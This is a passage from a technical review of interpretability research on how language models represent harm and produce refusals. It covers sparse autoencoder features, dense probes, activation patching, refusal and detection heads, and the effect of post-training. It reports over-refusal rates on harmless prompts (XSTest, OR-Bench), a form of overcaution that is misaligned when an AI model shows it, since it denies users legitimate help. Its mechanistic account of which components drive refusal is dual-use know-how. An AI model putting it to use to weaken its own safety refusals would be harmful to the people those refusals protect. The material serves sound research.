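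### Inserting words and searching for counterexamples

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed such a test for features that seem to represent reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning often contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects these words can separate reasoning from other text without representing any reasoning. The team set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

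- It is much more active on text that contains reasoning than on text that doesn't.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains words typical of reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, the team recorded each feature's highest activation in short pieces of reasoning and of ordinary web text. They compared the two groups using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations:

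d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 2.2 on reasoning text and 1.0 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups, d is 0.8. The team kept the 100 features with the highest d for each configuration (a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts).

The next step, token injection, tests the second criterion. The team looked up the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting short phrases. They then calculated d again, between the texts with and without the insertions, and classified each feature by its largest effect.

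| Largest effect of any insertion | Classification |
|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | Token-driven |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven |
| d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent |

Across 22 configurations, token injection activated 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, including weak effects. In the 14 configurations of the main experiment, 23 to 66 per cent of the candidates were fully token-driven.

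For the context-dependent features, the team used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting, then wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it was more than half the maximum on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted if activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each type.

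Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined as genuine, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The search is a strict test, because a capable model with ten attempts may find a few exceptions to almost any feature. Every feature failed, so we also don't know how reliable a feature would have to be to pass.

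A feature can fail the paraphrase test even if it doesn't depend on a particular word. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts similar to those that activated a feature. Many features with clear interpretations were inactive on the new texts, even though human reviewers confirmed that the texts were similar. On average, this happened more often in larger dictionaries. To distinguish a generally unreliable feature from one that depends on a word, a tester could paraphrase the text twice, keeping the suspected word in one version and replacing it in the other. A feature that detects the word should stay active only in the version that keeps it.

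### Applying the procedure to harm

Ma and colleagues did not test harm features. They do extend their warning to refusal features, which can correlate with particular phrases. Each step of their procedure could be adapted to harm:

| Step | For reasoning features | For harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Select candidates | Compare reasoning with ordinary text | Compare harmful and harmless requests on the same topics |
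| Inject tokens | Insert words typical of reasoning into ordinary text | Insert alarming words into harmless requests, which must remain harmless |
| Look for false alarms | Write text that has the suspected pattern but no reasoning | Write harmless requests that have the suspected pattern |
| Look for misses | Reword the reasoning | Reword harmful requests in mild language |

Token injection is harder to interpret for harm than for reasoning. Adding "wait" to an ordinary paragraph doesn't turn it into reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues appended alarming words to harmless prompts and found that when the models refused, they usually treated the word as part of the request. A feature that activates on such a prompt could therefore be responding to a possible harm. Researchers could instead place the word where it has an innocent meaning, as in "bath bomb", and ask people to confirm that the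 request is still harmless.

The token at which researchers measure the feature also matters. Ma and colleagues used the highest activation anywhere in the text, which would include a harm feature's response to "kill" even if the feature became inactive at "Python process". Measuring the feature at the end of the request as well would show whether it was still active after the later words.

A few counterexamples should not rule out a harm feature, since a model can have a concept of harm and sometimes misapply it. Suppose a feature is active on 90 per cent of harmful requests in mild words and on 10 per cent of harmless requests in alarming words. It follows harm more than wording, yet 1,000 of those harmless requests would supply about 100 counterexamples. Measuring both rates on prompts whose writers had not seen the feature's activations would be more informative than listing counterexamples.

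### Why sparsity can favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might learn the word "wait" more easily than reasoning itself. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = av + bg

Here v is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, and b sets its size. This varied content has an average squared length of b² and is spread evenly and at random over k − 1 directions, all perpendicular to one another and to v.

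The dictionary has one feature for each of the k directions, so it could reconstruct the activation perfectly. But the autoencoder also pays a penalty of λ for each unit of feature activation. For each direction, the cheapest solution is to reduce the size of the activation by λ/2, or to set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue's activation is therefore

max(a − λ/2, 0)

The varied content has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, because it is spread over so many. The important quantity is how large the reduction is compared with this typical size:

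u = (λ/2) / (b/√(k − 1)) = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem states that the expected share of the varied content that survives, measured by squared length, is at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

For λ/b = 0.2, this gives:

| Directions of varied content (k − 1) | Typical size in each direction | Reduction (λ/2) | u | Share kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1b | 0.1b | 1 | 48% |
| 900 | 0.033b | 0.1b | 3 | 0.3% |

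With 900 directions, content survives in a direction only if it is more than three times its typical size there. The exact shares that survive in this model are lower than these limits, at about 15 and 0.04 per cent. A cue with the same overall size as the varied content (a = b) shrinks only from b to 0.9b, so it keeps 81 per cent of its squared length however many other directions there are.

A similar result holds for autoencoders that allow a fixed number K of active features instead of being trained with a penalty. With k directions, the share of varied content they keep is at most K(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) / (k − 1). For K = 5, this limit falls from 63 per cent with 100 directions to 9 per cent with 900.

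The model is highly simplified. Real dictionaries usually contain more features than the activation has numbers, so the features' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The theorem also covers only how the autoencoder activates a fixed dictionary, not how it learns one. Ma and colleagues use the theorem to motivate their experiments and do not present it as a full account of training.

Whether the theorem applies to harm depends mainly on its assumption that the varied content has no direction in common across examples. If all harmful requests shared a harm direction, harm would be a stable cue, like the word "bomb", and the penalty would barely affect it. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction, which suggests that harm has at least some stable component, but the direction varied between risk categories, so part of harm may be spread out. The theorem explains how an autoencoder could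 keep the word and lose the meaning, but it does not predict that this will happen with harm.

### Features for single words

In July 2026, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to just one word and its variants. They identified them from the 20 tokens with the highest activations for each feature, using two measures. The gap ratio compares the highest activation v₁ with the second highest v₂:

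gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Activations of 10 and 6 give a gap ratio of 0.4. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 tokens that are the same word, so 15 occurrences of "bomb" give a purity of 0.75. To count as single-token, a feature must have a gap ratio of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6, and its token must be a complete word.

Only 364 of the 294,912 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, met these conditions, and 91 per cent of them were in the first layer. This low count is compatible with the high rates that Ma and colleagues found, because token injection can also activate a feature that responds to dozens of different words. A feature that responds to "bomb", "rifle" and "poison" could have low lexical purity and still depend entirely on words.

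To test whether the model needs these features, Cho and colleagues chose ones whose vectors closely matched the embedding of one word and ablated them one at a time. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, this lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than ablating control features did. In two small Gemma models, ablations in late layers mostly changed the output directly, while ablations in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

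A feature that detects only one word can still be causally necessary, so necessity isn't evidence that a feature represents a meaning. Cho and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the word, so their results don't show how much such features contribute to refusals.

A feature's layer also affects what it is likely to represent. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared features with the vectors a model uses to encode input tokens and predict output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognise particular input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that promote particular output tokens became steadily more common and made up over half of the features in the last layer. A supposed harm feature in an early layer is therefore more likely to be a word detector, and one in a late layer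 may only promote the refusal's wording, like the opening feature that Kazei studied. The middle layers are a better place to look for a harm concept.

The choice of autoencoder can also change the result of an ablation. Cho and colleagues tested one family of autoencoders on two Llama-based models, and the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed close to its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of ablated features. With a different family on two Gemma 2 models, the figure was only 62 to 71 per cent. The models differed as well as the autoencoders, but the team also found differences between autoencoders trained on the same model. If ablating a harm feature has no effect, researchers should repeat the test with another autoencoder before concluding that the model doesn't use what the feature represents.

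Researchers should also test the feature on many requests. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in different contexts and compared how the predictions of Gemma 2 2B changed. Even among interpretable features that affected the output, few had the same kind of effect in every context. A harm feature could similarly matter for one refusal and not for another.

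### Features learned from longer stretches of text

Most sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the activation at a single token, which rewards them for recording the details of individual words. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) instead averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One of its autoencoders learned to reconstruct a passage's average, and another learned to predict the neighbouring passage's average. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so predicting one from the other should favour features for the subject.

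The team trained these autoencoders and two token-level ones on the same text and the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. They then drew 1,000 features at random from each autoencoder and had a language model judge whether each feature's strongest examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. In the autoencoder that reconstructed averages, 34.8 per cent of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2 per cent in a standard token-level one.

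Another experiment used backtracking, where someone abandons a plan and tries a different one. "Wait" is a usual cue word for this, but a person can describe backtracking without it, and "Please wait by the entrance" uses it with no backtracking. The team chose one feature from each dictionary and tested each on backtracking passages with the usual cue words removed. The feature learned from averages detected 66 per cent of these passages, while the features from the two token-level autoencoders each detected less than 5 per cent. The feature learned from averages also mostly stayed inactive on passages that had the cue words but no backtracking.

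A harm feature should pass these two tests, and the result suggests that reasoning features perform poorly partly because of how researchers train autoencoders. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test harm, and their model had not been trained as an assistant. Many harmful requests are also shorter than the shortest passages they used. In a request of ten tokens, one alarming word still makes up a tenth of the average, so averaging would hide it much less than in a long passage.

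### Dense probes and random baselines

A dense probe is a linear probe that uses every number in the activation. A feature that isolated harm should recognise harmful requests about as well as a dense probe does. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dense probes with probes based on a few features in Gemma 2 9B. They expected the probes based on a few features to work better on new kinds of prompt, because a dense probe has more opportunity to pick up irrelevant differences.

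Their data included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it had. They kept some of the disguises and harmless tasks for testing only, and used different collections of prompts for the test.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Much worse than the dense probe | Usually worse, though close in some cases |
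| Several features, up to 50 | Nearly perfect | Worse than the dense probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The autoencoders' reconstructions also lost some information. A dense probe trained on them had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations.

The dense probe's score suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about harm beyond alarming words, because some of the harmless requests contained the same kind of text as the harmful ones. But those harmless requests all asked for a simple operation on a text, so the probe could have learned to recognise that kind of task instead. Tsatsos's probes did much worse on unfamiliar prompts, so near-perfect results may depend heavily on the training and test data.

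Features did help check the data. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions, and removed this and other differences in format. The correction also helped the dense probe, so the comparison may slightly understate the value of the autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well, and that adding autoencoder features to ordinary probes gave no consistent benefit.

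On the forum LessWrong, Sam Marks objected to treating such experiments as a test of whether autoencoders separate concepts well. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In that view, the experiments test the idea that a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts, and that idea could be false no matter how good the features are.

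A comparison with random baselines tests the features more directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of their parts at, or close to, random starting values. If the usual measures of quality depended on finding the model's own concepts, fully trained autoencoders should have done much better. The differences were small:

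| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Many features in the partly random autoencoders had convincing labels, such as words that express kindness. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A clear label and a good score on harmful prompts are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has isolated the model's concept of harm. Researchers could run the same search for harm features in a partly random autoencoder to see how good a match can arise by chance.

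But the baselines were not completely random. In the version that came closest to full training, each feature's vector could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. When the vectors could not move at all, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that the method fails.

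### When no harm feature turns up

A model may have a harm concept even if no single feature in the dictionary represents it. Suppose that harm has its own direction, but the autoencoder represents it as an equal sum of 20 perpendicular features, perhaps for things like weapons, fraud and threats. The cosine similarity between the harm direction and each feature is then 1/√20, or about 0.22. No single feature would closely match the harm direction, but a dense probe could still detect it perfectly.

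The autoencoder may also have failed to learn the concept. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features occurred much more often than others, as in real text, three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although these autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Harmful requests are rare in general text, so such autoencoders could easily miss a harm concept.

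Smith and colleagues considered both explanations for their own results. They also suggested that Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, and that the dense probe may have succeeded by combining many other concepts. The probe's success therefore doesn't prove that Gemma has a harm concept either.

A failed search for a harm feature would be stronger evidence that none exists if the same method, on the same activations, could find features for other concepts that are equally abstract and rare. The evidence would be stronger still if dense probes, trained on prompts that vary harm and wording separately, also failed at every layer and token position.

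## Swapping activations between prompts to trace the cause

Steering and ablation can show whether a direction or feature affects refusal, but only after researchers have chosen which one to test. Activation patching does not require them to choose one. They copy an activation that the model computed for one prompt into the same place while the model processes another. If the reply changes, the two activations differ in a way that affects it.

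### How activation patching works

Suppose a model refuses "How do I make a bomb?" but answers "How do I make a cake?" Researchers first run the model on the bomb question (the source run) and save its activations. They then run it on the cake question (the target run), replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the model represents whatever makes it refuse the bomb question.

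Counting refusals would miss small effects, so most studies use a score. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compare the words that typically open a refusal, such as "I" (as in "I'm sorry"), with the words that open a helpful reply, such as "Sure" or "Here":

G = log Σ e^z (refusal openers) − log Σ e^z (helpful openers)

Here z is the raw score that the model gives to a possible first token. A positive G means that the model leans towards refusing. The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

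effect = [G(patched target) − G(target)] / [G(source) − G(target)]

In an invented example with one opener of each kind, G is simply the difference between two raw scores.

| Run | "I" | "Here" | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb question (source) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Cake question (target) | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Cake question with one activation from the bomb question | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The effect is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5. The model now ranks "I" above "Here", although the patch closed only half of the gap. If the two runs had scored 1 and −9, an effect of 0.5 would have left G at −4, and the model would still have answered. An effect of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the replies change. When Foo and Lee lowered G by similar amounts in four models, the share of refusals that turned into answers ranged from none to three-quarters.

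Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the harmless run into the harmful one. This tests whether a component is necessary for refusal, whereas the first direction tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model refuse. Copying one component's activations into the harmless run causes a full refusal, an effect of 1. Replacing one component's activations in the harmful run changes nothing, an effect of 0, because the other component still causes refusal.

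### The pair decides what patching can show

A patch transfers only what differs between the two prompts. The bomb and cake questions differ in wording, topic and harmfulness, so an activation that carries any of these could cause the refusal, however precisely researchers locate it.

A test of whether a refusal depends on more than an alarming word should use two prompts that both contain the word. "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a process?" share "kill" but differ in harm. If copying an activation from the end of the first question makes the model refuse the second, that activation must carry more than the presence of "kill". Copying the activation at "kill" itself would change nothing, because the two questions are identical up to that word and the model computes the same activation there.

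The word that decides whether the request is harmful has to come before "kill", as in "In the bank, how do I kill the guard?" and "In the game, how do I kill the guard?" If swapping the activations at "kill" then changed whether the model refused, that would show the model had already combined the word with its setting. But these prompts differ by only one word, and a model could have learned to refuse when "bank" is followed by "kill". Researchers therefore need many pairs in which different words decide whether the request is harmful.

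Testing whether an effect is stable under rewording requires two requests with the same harm but different words, such as the cheque question with and without the word "forge". If the model refuses both, their scores are nearly equal, so calculating the normalised effect of patching between them means dividing by almost zero. Researchers can avoid this by patching from each harmful version into the same harmless request. Suppose the harmless request has a G of −4, and patching in the activation from the alarming version raises it to 1. If the activation from the mild version raises it to about 0, most of the effect survives the rewording. If G stays at −4, the effect depends on the word.

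The table shows what each explanation predicts when researchers patch from a harmful request into a harmless one.

| Source → target | Place | The model reacts only to the alarming word | The model uses a harm concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bomb → make a cake | At "bomb" | Refusal rises | Refusal rises |
| | End of the prompt | Refusal rises | Refusal rises |
| Kill the guard in the bank → kill the guard in the game | At "kill" | No change | Refusal may rise |
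| | End of the prompt | No change | Refusal rises |
| Fraud in mild words → harmless request | At the word that replaced "forge" | No change | Little change, since the harm depends on several words |
| | End of the prompt | No change | Refusal rises |

A patch at the end of the prompt may also copy a finished decision to refuse. Patching at the last token of the request reduces this problem, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations there group by harm.

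### Where a patch makes the model refuse

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, made such a map for the bomb and cake questions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Each patch replaced the activations at one token across three consecutive layers. Patches before "bomb" had no effect, as expected. At "bomb" itself, patches had an effect from the early layers on. At the next token, the question mark, they did almost nothing in the early layers but had their strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Averages over 40 pairs showed much the same pattern, with the effect moving to deeper layers at later tokens.

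Information that leads to refusal therefore moves from the word to the tokens after it. In the bomb question, the next token is also the last token of the request, so the strongest effect is where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. But every pair of prompts changed both the word and the harm, so the map would look the same whether the model passed on that the request is dangerous or only that the word was "bomb".

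The effect at the last token may be weaker partly because Hu and colleagues measured refusal by looking for a complete opening such as "I'm sorry". A patch at the last token in the last layers determines the first word of the reply, but the model generates the following words with access to the rest of the prompt, which is still about cake. Some patches produced "I'm" followed by "happy".

A second map shows how poor alignment between prompts can mislead. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, copied activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones in six models and found the largest effects in late layers and in the last quarter of the prompt. But in pairs such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and one for a tutorial on making a book, the word that differs is in the last quarter.

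The pattern across layers is also hard to accept. Replacing every token's activation at any one layer should reproduce the harmless output exactly, because the later layers compute only from those activations. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for prompts of equal length whose tokens line up. Ganguli and Moraffah instead report that the patch had almost no effect in the middle layers and moved the output further from the harmless one in the last layer. They suggest that the last layer contains a gate for refusal. Prompts of unequal length or an incomplete replacement could also explain the result, and either would make the map unreliable.

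Their measure adds another difficulty because it counts changes in the probability of every possible next token, including changes unrelated to refusal. In their worked example, the most likely next token before the patch was "calor", which does not begin a refusal.

### From detection heads to refusal heads

Patching can also test whether one component of a model affects another. Attention in each layer is split into several heads. Each head separately calculates how much information to take from each earlier token, then adds its output to the residual stream. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for heads that recognise harm and heads that produce refusals in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

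They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a minimal change in wording, such as explaining how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the word that differs:

detection score = average of [attention to the harmful word − attention to the neutral word]

A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair. The heads with the highest scores are the detection heads.

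To find the refusal heads, the team took the average activation at each layer while the model writes a refusal and subtracted the average while it writes a helpful reply. The difference gives a direction, and refusal heads are those whose output during a refusal has the largest projection onto it. Safety neurons meet the same condition, but they are single units in the small network in each layer, and each adds a fixed vector in proportion to its activity. These definitions select components that help write refusals, so they do not show that a "safety" neuron represents safety.

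Disabling the detection heads or the safety neurons reduced the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction much more than disabling random components did. The team then swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral runs and measured how much of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution this closed.

| Model | Neutral output into the harmful run | Harmful output into the neutral run |
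|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the refusal heads depend substantially on the detection heads' output. In every model, copying that output from the harmful run into the neutral run had a larger effect than the reverse, which fits the example of two components that can each cause a refusal. After the neutral output is copied into the harmful run, the rest of the model may still carry information about the harmful word. In Llama 3, the gap between the two runs was much smaller to begin with, and Chu and colleagues suggest that its path from detection to refusal is more spread out or partly bypasses these heads.

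This experiment measures how much the refusal heads contribute, not whether the model refuses. Llama 2 refused 69 per cent of a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, yet its refusal heads contributed no more at the end of OR-Bench prompts than at the end of neutral ones (0.145 and 0.148). In that model, at least, most refusals of harmless requests seem to occur without a stronger signal from these heads.

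The name "detection head" also implies more than the definition supports. A head that attends to "bomb" in any context would score high, while one that detects harm from several ordinary words together might score low, because it wouldn't attend strongly to any single word. The heads may therefore be word detectors, and the patching result would look the same if they were.

Chu and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing different kinds of prompt in three models. The detection heads contributed about three to four times as much to the refusal direction on harmful prompts as on OR-Bench's alarming but harmless ones. This is some evidence that the heads respond to more than alarming words. However, the two collections are not matched for the number or strength of such words, so a word detector could also respond more to the harmful prompts. Measuring the same heads on pairs of prompts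 that share "kill" would be a better test. If the last token attends less to "kill" when the target is a computer process, the heads' response depends on context.

### Equal attention to harmful and neutral words

Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-4B the end of the prompt attends no more to a harm word than to a neutral one. Summed over 128 heads, attention was 7.17 to the harm word and 7.36 to the neutral word, a difference within the margin of error. This seems to contradict the existence of detection heads, but several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

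A sum over all heads can hide a few selective ones. If attention to the harm word were 0.1 higher in each of four heads and about 0.003 lower in each of the other 124, the total would not change. Chu and colleagues chose the heads with the largest differences, which are the ones a total can hide. Choosing the largest of many differences also tends to overstate their size. The team checked that the refusal heads and safety neurons stayed much the same when a fifth of the pairs were left out, but reports no such check for the detection heads.

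The words also had different roles in the two studies. In Chu and colleagues' pairs, "bomb" is what the user wants to make, and a model has to take it into account to reply at all, whereas Zhang and colleagues appended a word unrelated to the request.

The models differ in design as well. Only 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B use standard attention. The other 24 carry forward a running summary of earlier tokens and have no attention weights that researchers could compare in the same way. The running-summary layers contributed 24 per cent of the shift along the direction that Zhang and colleagues studied, and standard attention contributed 3 per cent.

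Finally, a head can attend equally to "bomb" and "garden" and still send different information about them to the end of the prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, a classifier given only what the heads read from each word distinguished new harm words from neutral ones with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. Information about the word could also reach the end through the tokens in between, as the map by Hu and colleagues suggests. Calculating the detection scores of single heads in Qwen3.5-4B, with the same words both inside the request and appended to it, would show which of these differences matters.

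### Post-training changes which components cause refusal

The components behind refusal also depend on how developers train a model to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate good replies. The second also used supervised fine-tuning, but put written reasoning about whether the request was harmful before each reply. The third was preference training, which taught the model to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one.

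The team patched activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones, first for whole layers and then for single heads and networks in the five layers with the largest effects. Whole-layer effects peaked in the late layers of every model, but the important components differed between models. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, one attention head stood out with an effect of −0.33. The negative sign means that replacing the head's output made refusal more likely, so the head had been suppressing refusal. After training with reasoning, the network in a late layer dominated, with an effect of +0.90. Preference training spread the effect over several networks.

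In Gemma, the components had similar positive effects, between 0.24 and 0.47, after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The effects were more uneven after training with reasoning, with one late network promoting refusal and another working against it. In Qwen, networks mattered more than heads after all three kinds of training. In all three models, the refusal directions after supervised fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning.

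The same training methods had very different effects on over-refusal of XSTest's safe prompts:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models, possibly because it makes a model take the whole request into account before a single word triggers a refusal. The patching results cannot confirm this explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from an earlier study of the refusal direction and did not design the pairs to hold alarming words constant.

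Some of the differences between training methods may also be noise. Preference training used a different selection of prompts, because it needs both a good and a bad reply to each. When the team resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of components was stable after training with reasoning (a correlation of 0.93) but not after supervised fine-tuning (0.45) or preference training (0.39). Two runs of the same Gemma model gave different refusal results for 7 per cent of the harmless prompts. The evidence that training changes the components is stronger than the evidence for any particular component's role.

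### Where harm is easy to read and where it matters

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) found that harm influences refusal most at a different layer from the one where a probe best separates harmful from harmless prompts. Its method sorts activations into groups by similarity, without using labels. At the layers where the separation was clearest in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, almost every harmful prompt fell into a group that contained only harmful prompts. Grouping by word counts alone achieved this for only 27 per cent of them.

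Rumbelow then replaced the part of the activations that distinguished the harmful groups. Of the layers tested, replacing it in a middle layer changed refusal the most, and replacing it where the groups were most separate changed refusal much less. In Llama, the groups were already almost completely separate in that middle layer, so an intervention can work where harm is easy to read from the activations, but how easy it is to read does not predict how much the intervention changes refusal.

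Foo and Lee found an even larger contrast in a model that takes spoken requests. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of at least 0.997 at every layer where they tested its effect, but ablating it changed G by 0.1 at an early layer and by 7.1 at a middle one.

Ablating the direction at the early layer may have had a weak effect because later layers repaired the damage. When Foo and Lee ablated the directions in eight consecutive layers together, from the early layer to just before the middle one, G fell by 6.0. But the last of these layers has a large effect by itself, so the result does not show that repair explains the early layer's weak effect. The model may instead have had the information at the early layer without yet using it along that direction.

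Much of the effect also depended on which harmless prompts Foo and Lee used. Their original harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were commands in natural language. When they recomputed the direction with XSTest's naturally phrased safe prompts, the effect at the middle layer shrank from 7.1 to 1.8, though it was still far larger than at the early layer.

### Unnatural activations and backup components

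Patching creates combinations of activations that don't occur in ordinary use. After a patch in the middle of the cake question, one token carries information about a bomb while the others still describe a cake. The rest of the model may respond to this conflict in a way that reveals little about normal refusals. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite earlier evidence that interventions can push activations outside their usual range and make the model use pathways that are otherwise inactive. Minimal pairs limit the problem by keeping the two runs similar. Patching between harmful requests that the model refuses can also help, because the reply should hardly change if patching causes little general disruption.

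Researchers can also miss a real cause if backup components take over. Prakash and colleagues, for example, found features that switch on when others are ablated. Nguyen and colleagues steered the attention head in Gemma with the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, but refusals hardly changed. They suggest that the many other components with similar effects compensated. Patching in the other direction, or replacing several components at once, can reveal causes missed for this reason.

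### Learned directions that exceed the whole activation

An activation contains much besides harm, so researchers may want to copy only the part that represents it. Let Δ be the source activation minus the target activation. Copying only the component along a direction d of length 1 gives

x′ = x + (d · Δ)d

where x is the target activation. In distributed alignment search, a common method for finding d, a training procedure adjusts the direction until the patched model gives the source prompt's answer. Directions found in this way often change the output more than copying the whole activation does. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the typical score is two to three times as high.

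It is tempting to conclude that the method has isolated the concept from everything that interferes with it. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that the excess comes largely from the training objective. For small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. Let w describe how strongly the score G responds to each number in the activation. Then

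effect of the whole activation ≈ w · Δ

effect of direction d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

Suppose w is (1, 1) and Δ is (4, −3). Copying the whole activation raises the score by 4 − 3 = 1. Copying only the first number raises it by 4, and copying only the second lowers it by 3. The first number alone has four times the effect of the whole activation because the second offsets most of the first. This holds whatever the two numbers represent. A training procedure that rewards a larger effect will converge on a direction close to the first number. The best direction here has an effect of about 4.04.

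Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective. They trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input, rather than rewarding the source prompt's answer without limit. Across 14 models, the effect of patching just before the output was far above that target with the usual objective and close to it with the new one. At some places deeper inside the models, patching a direction found with the usual objective had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

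Their tasks included grammar, the sentiment of film reviews and the languages of cities, but the effect of a direction trained to transfer refusal could be inflated in the same way. Researchers who report such an effect should also report what happens when they copy the whole activation at the same layer and token. If copying the whole activation has no effect, an effect from the learned direction is poor evidence that the model normally uses information about harm at that point. Directions computed by subtracting averages, such as the harmfulness direction, carry less of this risk because the calculation does not optimise for a large effect on refusal. Computing many such directions and keeping the one that changes refusals most brings some of the risk back.
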